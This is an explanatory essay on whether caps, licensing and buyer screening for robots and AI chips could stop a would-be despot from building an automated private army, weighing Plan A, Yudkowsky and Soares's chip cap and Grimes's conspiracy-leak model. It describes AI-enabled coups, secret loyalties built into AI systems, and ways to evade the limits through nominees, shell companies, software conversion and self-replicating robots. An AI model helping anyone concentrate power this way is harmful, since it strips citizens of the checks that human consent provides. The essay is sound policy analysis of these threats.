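# Can limits on what people may buy or own stop a would-be despot?

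## What would be limited, and whom the limits are meant to stop

A possession limit is a legal rule on what, or how much, a private person or firm may buy or hold. Most such limits are meant to prevent accidents and ordinary crime. Some people now propose them to prevent a rarer danger: a rich enough person could buy a force of armed robots and take over a country without persuading any soldiers to join. Lawmakers would limit private holdings of armed robots, of the computer chips that run them, or of large numbers of either. These limits are meant to stop a would-be despot, a person who seeks unaccountable rule over a state by force or the threat of it.

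People have worried about the size of one man's armed following since at least Aristotle, who asked in the *Politics* (book III, chapter 15) whether a lawful king should have guards. He answered that the king needs some force to uphold the law, and that it should be stronger than any individual or group but weaker than the people as a whole. He thought earlier Greeks had followed this rule when they gave guards to a man they had made dictator, and he recalled that when Dionysius asked the Syracusans for a bodyguard, someone advised them to give him only that many. Because the rule compares two forces, a ruler can break it by strengthening his own or by weakening the people.

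Around 560 BC, Peisistratus was a war hero and the leader of one of Athens's three factions. He wounded himself and his mules, drove his wagon into the marketplace and claimed that his enemies had tried to kill him. He asked for a bodyguard, and the Athenians voted him one over the objections of Solon, the city's old lawgiver. The guards were citizens who carried clubs instead of spears. Peisistratus used them to seize the Acropolis, the fortified hill above the city, and began to govern.

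Within about five years, the other two factions combined and drove Peisistratus out. A marriage alliance brought him back, but he fell again. In exile he grew rich near Mount Pangaeus in the north, hired mercenaries and gathered allies from Thebes, Naxos, Argos and Eretria. After some ten years he returned, won a battle at Pallene and took Athens. He then called the citizens to a parade in full armour and spoke so quietly that they could not hear him. He drew them up to the entrance of the Acropolis and kept talking while his men collected their weapons and locked them away. Afterwards he told the crowd to go home and mind their own affairs. He had first seized the city with some men carrying clubs, but according to the ancient account, his rule was secure only after he had brought in a paid army and disarmed the population.

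### Why tyrants have needed other people

Aristotle also saw that a monarch cannot rule alone. No one can oversee everything, so a monarch relies on others to watch, listen and act for him, and they will not do what he wants unless they are his friends. Aristotle wrote that citizens guard a king, while a tyrant hires mercenaries to guard him against the citizens. The tyrant still depends on these mercenaries, who expect to be paid and can leave.

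This dependence restrains a despot at several stages. When he recruits, each person he approaches may report him. On the day of the coup, soldiers may refuse to fire. Later the regime needs clerks to collect taxes and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them may work slowly, strike or change sides once the ruler looks weak. This restraint is unreliable, since soldiers have shot their fellow citizens for many tyrants. But persuading people takes time and money and risks exposing the plot, and a ruler who depends on persuasion must keep a fair number of people reasonably content.

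Dictators today rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. If AI systems aligned with the dictator's commands did that work, there would be no supporters to desert. The dictator could field an army and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty. An armed robot force, in this sense, is a body of armed machines, on the ground or in the air, that act together on the orders of one person or a small group.

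Most of their discussion concerns states, but they add that a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier could do it very rapidly. That speed depends on their forecast of an industrial explosion, a period in which AI and robots multiply the world's productive capacity. Someone who doubts the forecast can still accept the point about loyalty, but should expect a non-state actor's build-up to be slower and much easier to notice.

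### How the worry took its modern form

In his talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Daniel Suarez (2013) said that in 1400 the best weapons were armour and castles, which only a few men could afford, and those few ruled. By his account, firearms and cannon then made the number of soldiers matter more than noble fighters, so rulers came to need more of their people and gradually shared power with them. Robots that choose and kill their own targets need very few people, so Suarez feared that they could reverse a five-century trend toward democracy. He also expected factories to copy successful designs and sell them on the grey market, until armed action became an option for criminal organisations, private enterprise and "even powerful individuals". He wanted a treaty banning such weapons. He also wanted civilian robots to have a cryptographically signed identity,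 burned in at the factory, so that anyone could track them through public places.

In an online discussion of the talk that year, commenters spelled out what Suarez had left implicit, that drones, unlike human soldiers, cannot mutiny. The best objection there was that even a drone that can fire on its own needs people to fuel it, load it, repair it and send it to the right place. One commenter quoted Air Force figures showing that it took about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone aloft for 24 hours, and all of them would have to go along with the coup. (Another replied that the drone probably needed fewer people per hour in the air than a fighter jet.) The objection holds as long as the support work needs people, but general-purpose robots might take over that work.

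The same discussion covered four dangers that are often confused. A democracy might automate its army and then lose control of it to a plotter; a hostile state might conquer others with robots; a sitting dictator might use robots to stay in power; or a private person might build his own force. Limits on what private persons may own directly address the last danger but barely affect the others. Several commenters thought the last danger was the least plausible, because so many engineers would have to work for the tyrant. Someone defending the idea replied that the engineers need not know what they were working on. A firm could have them build machines that were nearly weapons, call the machines something else, and leave a handful of insiders to finish them.

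The economist Noah Smith (2014), in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, tied the danger to private wealth. He argued that guns had given ordinary people power, because a farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life. Even Stalin and Mao, in his account, needed popular support. Once robot armies cost less than infantry, "Robot Lords" could ignore popular opinion and refuse to pay taxes that might otherwise support people who had lost their jobs to robots. *The New Gunpowder* (2014), a response in First Things, summarized the argument as the claim that whoever controls the robots rules.

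The history in both versions is doubtful. Smith granted that the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship might have freed the peasants, and mass armies with guns served some of the worst tyrannies. The argument about consent doesn't depend on this history, because it assumes only that soldiers, unlike obedient machines, can refuse orders.

In *The future of war is the future of society*, which Asia Times republished in 2025, Smith claimed that Ukraine had since proved him right, because drones cause most daily casualties there. He is right that drones dominate, but he also acknowledges that human pilots still fly them, that the pilots must stay fairly near the front, and that the supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once. The war shows that machines can replace riflemen, but not yet that an army can do without the consent of the people who operate the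 machines.

On October 22, 2025, Elon Musk used Tesla's quarterly earnings call to defend a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion in stock, which could raise his stake in the company from 13% to nearly 29%. Speaking about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, he asked whether he would have "at least a strong influence over that robot army" if Tesla built it (Fortune, 2025). A longer extract in Electrek (2025) makes it plainer that he worried about building it and then losing his job. He also told investors that he wanted voting control, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). Shareholders approved the plan. *Elon Musk is betting Tesla's future isn't about cars at all* (Gold, 2026) reports that the full award requires Tesla to deliver one million Optimus robots within ten years.

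Musk was arguing about corporate control, and it would be unfair to read a plot into this. Optimus is a machine for factories and housework. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now expects the first customer deliveries in late 2027 and is still having trouble with the hands. Still, his question matters for possession limits, because a manufacturer holds the machines before any customer does, and a limit that applied only to buyers would not cover it. Until the machines are delivered, who commands them depends on who can dismiss whom at the company.

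### Four kinds of limit, and what they would apply to

The bluntest limit on possession is a ban on any private person holding the good. Suarez's treaty would go further by binding governments as well.

A quantity cap limits how many of a good each owner may have. A farm might be allowed ten heavy drones but not a thousand. Caps suit goods that are harmless in small numbers. Enforcing a cap requires counting what each owner has, and the law must specify whether forty companies controlled by the same person count as one owner. It must also address nominee buyers, which are people or firms that buy in their own names for someone else.

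Licensing is a stronger limit than registration. A buyer who needs a licence must first get permission, which the authority may refuse, whereas registration only requires owners to report what they hold. Registration does not block any purchase by itself, but it creates a record from which an official might notice that one buyer's holdings keep growing. Suarez's factory-set identity for robots is close to registration.

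Buyer screening requires the seller to check who the customer is, and perhaps what the goods are for, before handing them over. It acts earliest of the four against a suspicious purchaser, but it works only as well as the seller's knowledge and honesty allow.

Lawmakers would also have to choose which good to limit. A robot with a gun mounted on it is easy to define and has few private uses, so a ban would do little harm. A robot that carries boxes is a dual-use good, one with ordinary civilian uses that can also serve as a weapon or help make one, and banning it would be absurd if such machines became common. This is why there is interest in limiting chips instead. If every capable robot needs an advanced chip and only a few firms make them, then chips are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input, made or sold by few firms, that a capability depends on. Watching a few chipmakers is easier than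 watching every workshop that can attach a weapon to a robot.

All of these are limits on goods. A limit on spending would restrict how much a person may pay for some purpose, such as private security, so it could also cover wages and rentals. A limit on wealth would restrict how much a person may own in total, whatever he means to do with it. Ostracism in Greek democracies loosely resembled a limit on wealth, since it sent away for some years a man who seemed too powerful because of his riches or the number of his friends.

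A ceiling on private wealth becomes less effective as robots get cheaper. Suppose a force strong enough to rule needs *N* robots at a price *p* each. A wealth ceiling *W* prevents one person from buying the whole force only while *W* is less than *N* × *p*. With invented figures, 50,000 robots at $20,000 each cost $1 billion. If the price drops to $5,000, the same force costs $250 million, and a ceiling between those amounts no longer prevents the purchase. A cap on the number of robots does not depend on their price, although it might need tightening if each robot became more capable. However, a wealth ceiling also limits spending on things that a cap on robots does not cover, including mercenaries and bribes.

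### The despot and the terrorist

Much of the intuition behind weapons control comes from terrorism and applies poorly to would-be despots. A terrorist can achieve his aim with one successful attack, even if he dies in it. A would-be despot has to survive, and he needs a large force that he can sustain. He must guard the ministries and power stations, fight whatever forces the army sends against him, replace the machines he loses, and keep doing all this until people give in.

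MacAskill and Moorhouse also separate the two dangers, discussing highly destructive technologies under one heading and the concentration of power under another, though drones appear under both. They calculate that ten billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would fill about 160,000 cubic metres, less than the volume of a large aircraft hangar. Such a swarm would be a terrifying means of slaughter, but it could not collect taxes or staff a checkpoint, and a despot wants subjects to rule. The threat of it might still cow a government, so the two dangers are not entirely separate.

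This contrast determines whom a quantity cap can stop. If a terrorist needs three machines, a cap of ten per owner won't stop him, and only a ban, a licence or good screening might. The same cap could greatly hinder a despot. To gather the 50,000 machines in the earlier example, he would need 5,000 owners, including himself. Nearly all of them would have to lend their names and keep quiet, which would restore some of the dependence on other people that the robots had removed. If the law treats each company as an owner, however, he could get around the cap with 5,000 shell companies. The authorities could also miss his first 10,000 machines and still stop him by noticing the next 10,000, whereas a terrorist may succeed if they miss him once.

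Peisistratus is a hard case for caps because his first guard took the Acropolis even though it was small and armed with clubs. A modern plotter might likewise need only a modest force for the first few hours, if the state's own army would then obey whoever held the capital. A cap meant to prevent a long occupation would be far too high to stop him. Caps work best against an outsider who would need his own machines both to take power and to keep it.

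Defenders of possession limits think that rules on armed robots, chips or bulk purchases would keep that outsider from building an army without burdening everyone else too much. Some critics reply that he could evade the rules by buying through nominees, converting civilian machines or using foreign suppliers. Others think the rules would bind the wrong people. They worry about AI-enabled coups, in which AI systems do the work of human accomplices, and think the most likely ones would come from people the limits exempt. Their main examples are an executive takeover, in which a sitting head of government seizes unchecked power, and a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person's interests. A further group would target large fortunes directly or spread power more widely, for instance through universal basic capital, which gives every citizen income-producing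 assets. Still others would let people own what they like but control what the machines may do, mainly through law-following AI, which is designed to refuse unlawful orders, even from its owner.

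## The case for limits on buying and owning

A would-be despot who relies on robots instead of soldiers has to acquire the robots. The case for limits on buying and owning rests on four premises: seizing a country takes many machines, the machines need inputs that only a few firms make, anyone who gathers that many machines leaves traces, and the state can act on those traces before the force is ready.

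The case for a cap on robot ownership depends on it taking far more robots to seize a capital than any farm or hospital would want. If five were enough, lawmakers would have to ban robots outright.

Limits on buying and owning are most likely to work on computer chips, because each chip can go to only one buyer at a time, while anyone can copy a program. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a commentary on a paper about governing AI through computing power, has a section headed "Hardware is Easy to Restrict".

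Governments already keep some of the records they would need to trace ownership. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* show how American drone rules developed. In 2016 Congress ordered work on standards for remotely identifying drones, their operators and their owners. A court struck down the registration rules for small drones in May 2017, and Congress restored them that December. In 2018 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to publish, where practicable, a quarterly spreadsheet of registrations with each owner's city, state and zip code, but that requirement has since lapsed.

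A list of robot owners doesn't show a running total for each owner, and nobody would spot a robot army in national figures. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together, describes a hypothetical US cap of 80 million robots in 2032. A force of 10,000 would be one in every 8,000 of the robots allowed under that cap.

Whether the state can act in time depends partly on how fast a plotter can acquire machines. Suppose he needs *N* machines and receives *r* a month, the authorities notice when he has *n*, and they take *m* months to stop him. They stop him in time if *n* + *r* × *m* is less than *N*. As an invented example, say he needs 10,000 machines, and the authorities notice at 2,000 and take six months. If he gets 500 a month, they stop him at 5,000, but if he gets 2,000 a month, he has 14,000 by the time they act. The assumption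 that the state can act in time is therefore much safer while robots are slow to make. A low cap also helps because it lets officials step in at a smaller *n*.

### Would a government let it happen?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks governments would step in because they "have the right and motivation to prevent rich people from building large automated armies". He was arguing online with people who expected AI to leave only the owners of machines with any leverage. He suspected that even today, if Elon Musk were building thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes, the federal government would get involved. He thought the defence establishment would scrutinise the project much more closely if it believed Musk's army might win.

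He compared the danger to that of American defence contractors, who could in theory equip a private force and overthrow the government, though this is not close to feasible. He then asked his opponents whether they expected defence officials not to realise that an automated private army was possible, to be unable to monitor well enough to notice one, or to lack the political power to impose safeguards.

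One participant answered that the contractors are harmless only because they would have to organise many people in secret. "An AI army doesn't snitch", the participant said, so one person in full control of it need not worry that the FBI will hear of the plan or that the public will refuse to go along. Christiano accepted much of this, agreeing that a coup is easier when the plotter doesn't have to coordinate many people and that the government's present efforts to prevent one rely on that difficulty.

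The reply is right that replacing soldiers with robots can remove informants inside the force. But the salesman who sold the robots, the driver who delivered them and the electrician who wired the warehouse can still talk. If the state loses its informants inside the force, it needs better records and more informants outside it, which is a reason for possession limits.

Christiano himself proposed no cap. His argument is about vigilance, and a government could be vigilant without one. What a cap adds is a legal ground for acting early. If a man owns 5,000 unarmed cargo robots and no law limits the number, an official who wants to stop him has to show that he is plotting something. Under a cap of ten, he broke the law at the eleventh robot, and his intentions don't matter. (A participant in the same argument said that his main fear was generals or heads of government with an army that the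 state had already automated, and a cap on private owners does nothing about them.)

### Eight chips each

The most concrete cap proposed is on chips. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They would make it illegal for an individual to own more than, say, eight unmonitored H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and nine would cost at least $270,000. The example leaves room for larger holdings if they are monitored.

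Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be foolish to find out exactly how large a data centre can get before it becomes risky, though they do not claim to know that nine chips are dangerous. In their view, a limit set too low would stop a few people from pursuing some interesting projects, whereas everyone would die if it were set too high. They admit that the law would have drawbacks and take no joy in proposing it. They also want to ban research, because they expect the limit to fail eventually as people study existing AI models and invent methods efficient enough to stay under any threshold based on computing power.

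These limits were designed to prevent dangerous AI development, and the case for them doesn't carry over neatly to despots. The argument from lopsided stakes applies in part, because a dictatorship that no one can remove is a very large loss, even if it is smaller than extinction. But limits on robots would be a greater burden, since plenty of firms may want eleven robots, while hardly anyone wants nine H100s at home. A low cap on robots would need generous licences for warehouses and farms, and a plotter could try to get one by posing as a businessman.

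The cap may also cover the wrong chips. Training an AI model takes many powerful chips working together. Running a robot with a finished model takes far less computing power, so an owner with 10,000 robots could give each its own modest processor. A cap aimed at despots would have to cover the processors that go into robots, or the robots themselves.

### Registration as ordinary paperwork

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responds to the many people who associate limits on owning chips with a police state. He defends Plan A, which has no per-person cap on chips. Chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell. Data centres would also register and would have to prove that they could withstand cyber-attacks.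 Eventually, their chips would carry software that either the United States or China could use to halt the chips.

Alexander compares regulating chips to how America regulates Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and are inspected, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can search. A month of Xanax still costs about $14. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of aggravation and sometimes serious shortages, but nobody calls the system a global panopticon. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, he argues, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent. He also thinks the industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th, though he says in a footnote that this is a guess.

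He concedes other drawbacks. If the world's output of consumer electronics roughly doubled, governments might have to tax ordinary computers or redesign their chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) after 2030. He also admits that enforcement can do more damage than the rule itself, since bans on cocaine led to no-knock raids and helped create the cartels. Smugglers already trade in controlled chips, so he can't assume that controls on chips will turn out like those on Xanax rather than those on cocaine.

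He also points out that some of this has already happened. By his account, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 for selling certain chips to China, and hardly anyone complained. The rules required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and to certify the physical security of their customers' customers.

One critic of the essay, a hobbyist who builds home computers from old server parts, pointed out that high-end chips get cheaper every year, so a threshold that affects nobody today will eventually cover the chips he buys. Others objected to the distinction between AI chips and the rest. They said that graphics and AI both come down to multiplying and adding, so a chip that can draw a game can also train a model, though slowly. They also expected manufacturers to design the best chip that falls just under any legal threshold, which would force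 officials to move it again. Alexander's defenders replied that AI chips are several orders of magnitude faster because they have large dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices and a great deal of very fast memory, and that arbitrary lines are common in law.

Defenders of limits have the stronger argument about training the largest models. Alexander himself notes that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because they lose so much performance to delays and memory limits. That argument doesn't apply to robot armies, whose chips don't need to act as a single computer. The hobbyist's worry is relevant there, because the chips that would run a robot army may be very similar to the chips in everything else.

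Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who once worked for the British government, objects that the plan "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes this objection and replies that the American government can already see into data centres, take over a company under emergency powers or block a model with export controls. It says the plan's monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now. This is a fair answer about a few dozen giant data centres, but a weaker one about a register of everyone who owns robots, because such a list would be new and would help a ruler who wanted to disarm the population.

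According to Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to the plan, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so slowing it down doesn't justify large sacrifices. This objection is weaker against limits aimed at despots. The case for those limits depends only on robots becoming competent, obedient and cheap, which could happen without superintelligence. A sceptic can still say that cheap, competent robots are some way off. A legislature could reasonably respond by writing the law now and having it take effect when robot sales pass a set figure.

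Plan A limits only the total number of robots. Each country would cap its production and charge for permits, at around $200,000 per robot in the scenario, so permits for a force of 10,000 would cost $2 billion. That would stop most rich people, but defenders of possession limits worry about the few who could afford it.

### A thousand people who must keep quiet

A cap on how many machines one person may own forces a plotter to recruit other buyers. If he needs 10,000 machines and the cap is ten per owner, he needs 999 nominees besides himself. Suppose each nominee independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plan before the coup, and one leak is enough to ruin it. Then the chance that the plan stays secret is 0.99^999, or about 1 in 23,000.

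That looks like a decisive argument for caps, but almost all of the work is done by the 1%, which is an assumption. David Grimes, a physicist, tried to measure the figure. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, took three secrets that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and bad forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. From the number of people involved and the years it lasted, he worked out the lowest leak rate per person that fits. His formula for the chance of exposure within *t* years is

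*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]),

where *N* is the number of conspirators and *p* is each one's yearly chance of leaking. The NSA case gave the lowest *p*, about 4 in a million. With 999 nominees, the risk of exposure is then only about 0.4% a year, and the plotter could take a decade over his preparations and still run a risk of only about 4%.

The same cap is therefore nearly unbeatable or nearly useless, depending on *p*. The low figure deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because Grimes chose it to favour the conspirators. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have come out even if everyone involved had been extremely discreet. For the NSA he counted all 30,000 employees as conspirators, although most of them can't have known about the programme, and counting more people for a secret that lasted six years lowers the estimate of *p*. For the FBI he counted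 500 forensic staff, and *p* came out 60 times higher. At that rate, 999 nominees run a risk of exposure of about 20% a year. Counting only the 28 examiners whose hair analysis was at issue, the same method gives a yearly *p* of about 0.4%, and the risk for 999 nominees rises to about 63% in the first year and 95% within three. Grimes had a reason to use the larger number, since the whistleblower exposed problems well beyond hair analysis, but the estimate clearly depends on who is counted as knowing the secret.

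The level of the cap matters as well. For the same force of 10,000:

| Cap per owner | Nominees needed | Secret survives if each has a 1% chance of talking | Yearly risk of exposure at Grimes's lowest rate | Yearly risk at his FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 91% | 0.004% | 0.2% |

A cap of 1,000 would barely hinder the plotter on any of these assumptions. He can probably find nine loyal people, since earlier tyrants had more supporters than that.

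Nominees may be less discreet than NSA staff. The agency vets its employees, many of them believe in the work, and they risk prison if they talk. A nominee under a possession limit risks prison if he keeps quiet. He is in it for money or as a favour, and someone else can offer him more. On the other hand, he may not know much. Grimes counts only people who know about the deception, and a nominee who thinks he is helping a friend dodge a tax can't reveal a coup. But he does know that the ten robots in his name belong to someone else. A cap turns that from an ordinary business arrangement into an offence he can confess to, which would give the police a lead.

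So lawmakers can partly choose *p*. The plot is more likely than not to come out once each nominee's overall chance of talking passes about 1 in 1,400. If a reward for informers raised that chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance of the secret surviving would drop from 37% to 5%. A cap with rewards and immunity for nominees who come forward is therefore a much stronger law than a cap alone.

Two assumptions make the cap look more effective than it may be. First, Grimes treats leaks as independent, as he does again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), but real nominees might be cousins or employees who stay silent together. Second, he assumes that one leak ruins the plot, but the nominee who talks might know only a go-between, in which case the plotter loses ten robots and carries on. However, the model also understates the cap's effect by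 leaving out discovery by outsiders, such as a clerk who notices that many people on one street have each bought exactly ten.

### What the law forbids now

The closest US federal law comes to a limit on owning armed robots is a rule about flying them. Since October 2018 it has been illegal to operate a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without FAA authorisation. FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) defines such a weapon as anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury, and gives the civil penalty as up to $25,000 per violation. The fine is a real deterrent to someone who mounts a flamethrower on a quadcopter, but it hardly matters to a would-be despot, who would break the rule only when he flew his drones and by then would have little reason to worry about a fine. The rule also doesn't cover ground robots or limit how many drones anyone may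 own.

Some legislatures have passed or considered limits on armed drones and robots that apply before anyone uses the weapon. In 2015, Nevada made it a felony to weaponise a drone, whether or not anyone fires it. Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill in 2023 to ban the manufacture, sale and operation of robots with weapons mounted on them. In Britain, the Firearms Act 1968 requires a private person to have the government's written authority to possess a machine gun, so possessing a robot that carries one is illegal without that authority, even if nobody switches the robot on.

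All of these rules concern weapons. Even bans on private armies are aimed at armed men. A person who bought 10,000 unarmed robots and kept the guns elsewhere, or hadn't bought them yet, wouldn't break any of these rules. A cap on the number of robots a person may buy or own would close that gap, but it would also burden innocent people more than any other part of the idea.

### Punishing people who have harmed nobody

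Someone who breaks a limit by buying an eleventh robot has hurt no one. He may have bought it because the tenth keeps breaking down. Punishing him seems to reverse the order of crime and punishment. This objection is strongest for dual-use goods, because nearly all their owners are harmless.

Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick left some room for such laws. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he argued that a community may forbid a risky activity to protect itself, but if the activity is a normal and important part of people's lives, the community must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example was an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. Because the ban makes them safer but leaves him worse off, they owe him something, perhaps the cost of taxis. By this standard the state may cap robots if it compensates the owners whom the cap puts at a disadvantage,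 by licensing them quickly or paying for the supervision it requires. It would owe nothing to a man who wanted a private arsenal, since keeping one is not a normal part of people's lives.

Nozick also considered a stricter principle: if an act does no harm unless someone later decides to do wrong, others may forbid it only if the actor plans it as a step toward that wrong. This would protect the owner of 10,000 idle robots until someone proved his intentions. The principle is good for most purchases, but it fits badly here because the state is unlikely to have proof of intent in time, and because a mistake might leave no courts to punish the wrong afterwards.

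In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. But they worry that offences based on what someone might do next treat him as a hazard to manage rather than a responsible person who could still decide not to do it. This concern is strongest when the penalty is prison.

A legislature could grade the penalties, which would answer most of the objection that limits punish people for what they might do. Under a cap of ten robots, officials could require the owner of an eleventh to register it, sell it or pay a modest fine, without treating the owner as a criminal. The law could reserve prison for people who lie about whom they are buying for, since they have already done something wrong. This would also target the people a plotter needs, because he could evade the cap through nominees only if hundreds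 of them told that lie.

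## The case that the limits will be evaded

Critics of possession limits think a would-be despot could escape the penalties by assembling his force without visibly breaking any limit. They describe six ways to do this, each of which weakens a premise of the case for limits: that the machines need inputs from a few firms, that gathering them leaves traces, or that the state can act on those traces in time.

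### Buying through other people

Nominee buyers and shell companies weaken the premise that purchases can be traced. The records still exist, but they are spread across hundreds of names, each holding no more than the cap allows.

Money is unlikely to stop a rich plotter who takes this route. The G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, sells for around $13,500, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), so 10,000 would cost $135 million. Paying each of 999 nominees an illustrative $50,000 would add about $50 million. The larger obstacle is the risk that someone talks. That risk could be tiny or overwhelming, depending on a leak rate that nobody has measured well.

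Inspections would help because they don't depend on anyone talking. Suppose officials visit a random 1% of registered owners each year. On average they would visit ten of the 1,000 people on the plotter's list (including him), and the chance that they miss all of them is about 0.004%. If he has already moved the robots to a warehouse, the owners they visit will have none to show. He can avoid this by leaving the robots with the nominees until the last moment, but then he can't train the force, and some nominees may have sold their robots.

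A plotter could buy robots through shell companies, which cost less than human accomplices and can't reveal the plot. One lawyer could run hundreds of them. The remedy is to count robots by the person who ultimately controls the company, and to refuse a sale to any company that won't name that person. A plotter could still have someone falsely claim to control a company, but he would then need a human accomplice for each company, or at least for every ten robots.

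### Converting lawful machines

A firm might own 10,000 robots for ordinary warehouse work and make them dangerous with new software or added parts in the week before an attack. Officials who need six months to respond may see nothing suspicious until the force is nearly ready, which weakens the premise that the state can act in time.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that generally capable robots might be "one software update or hack away" from carrying out an attack. The paper is concerned with hostile states and rogue AI, but an owner is better placed than either, since he can change the software on his own machines without breaking in.

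Vermeer and his co-authors also warn that some manufacturers might design robots that meet a ban's strict definition but defeat its purpose, and that inspections would be hard to scale up to the number of robots in use. For example, if a rule counts a robot as armed only when a weapon is fitted, a maker could sell one that is complete except for the weapon.

Converted machines are worse for fighting than machines built for it. One designed to move boxes, for example, has no protection and may perform badly in a fight. The plotter can't find out how badly without tests that somebody might see, and he still has to get weapons, which older laws restrict. These problems matter a great deal if he expects to fight an army, but much less if he expects to surprise a few guards.

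Possession limits can counter evasion by capping unarmed robots too, counting them by physical abilities such as strength and mobility. RAND's proposals mostly restrict what robots can do rather than how many someone may own.

### Building instead of buying

Screening people who buy robots won't catch someone who builds his own. If he can also make the parts, or get by with common ones, the premise that a few firms control what he needs is weaker.

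In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, the philosopher and former Royal Marine Tom Simpson responded to an open letter calling for a ban on developing offensive automated weapons. He thought a ban might hold for sophisticated weapons, which have few makers and visible factories. But he found it "deeply implausible" that a ban would hold for low-end technology, "the kind you can build in your basement", because so many people could make it.

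Simpson's example of the Kalashnikov partly undercuts his argument, because a state supplied the rifles. By his account, the Kalashnikov became the rifle of small wars largely because the Soviet Union armed insurgents with it, and its stocks spread further after the Soviet collapse. A would-be despot needs thousands of machines, and a basement workshop won't produce that many in any useful time, though it can make dangerous weapons.

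An owner can get around a cap on purchases if his robots can build more robots. Suppose the law lets him buy ten. After the stock doubles ten times, he has 10,240 robots but has bought only ten, so he has stayed within the cap. This takes ten years if the stock doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every month.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published the best-known estimates of how fast this could go. Its note *the industrial explosion* describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then fully automated robot factories replace the workers. With current physical technology, these factories could copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, machines that build structures at a very small scale. In the podcast *When will AI transform the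 physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would set.

Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar yearly figure by a more transparent method. He starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and combines them with data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He then assumes that production needs no human labour and calculates the fastest rate at which every industry could grow while the economy still produced all the inputs that growth required. At that rate, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months.

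Doubling also changes how many machines the plotter has by the time the authorities stop him. The previous section assumed that he receives a steady number each month. If his stock instead doubles every *d* months, and the authorities notice it at *n* machines and take *m* months to stop him, he has *n* × 2^(*m*/*d*) machines by then. The last column of the table assumes that they notice at 2,000 machines and take six months.

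| Doubling time | Basis | From 10 robots to 10,000 | Robots when the authorities arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Binder, half of output reinvested | about 17 years | about 2,500 |
| 1 year | Binder; *the industrial explosion* | about 10 years | about 2,800 |
| 1 month | illustration | about 10 months | 128,000 |
| 1 week | fast case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | about 10 weeks | over 100 billion on paper |

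If his target is 10,000 robots, the authorities lose if the doubling time is shorter than about two and a half months. If the number doubled every month, the authorities would have to notice him by the time he had about 150. The last figure in the table is unrealistic, because materials, power and space would run out long before he reached it.

The largest objection to these estimates is that they assume AI that can do human cognitive work, and Binder himself writes that current systems are not close to this. Even if such AI arrived today, he adds, the automated factories would still have to be built, and the machine tools for building them would be scarce. He expects the economy's production to take several years to double the first time. Another objection is that some jobs will resist automation. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other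 19 could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. He also thinks growth may be faster than he estimates, since his estimate assumes production methods designed around human workers.

A more important objection for a private plotter is that Binder's yearly doubling describes a whole economy with its own mines, steelworks and chip plants, and ten robots in a barn have none of these. A commenter on *the industrial explosion* argued for robots grown from living tissue. Fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days, and the commenter thought biological robots would also avoid the complicated worldwide supply chains that ordinary robots depend on.

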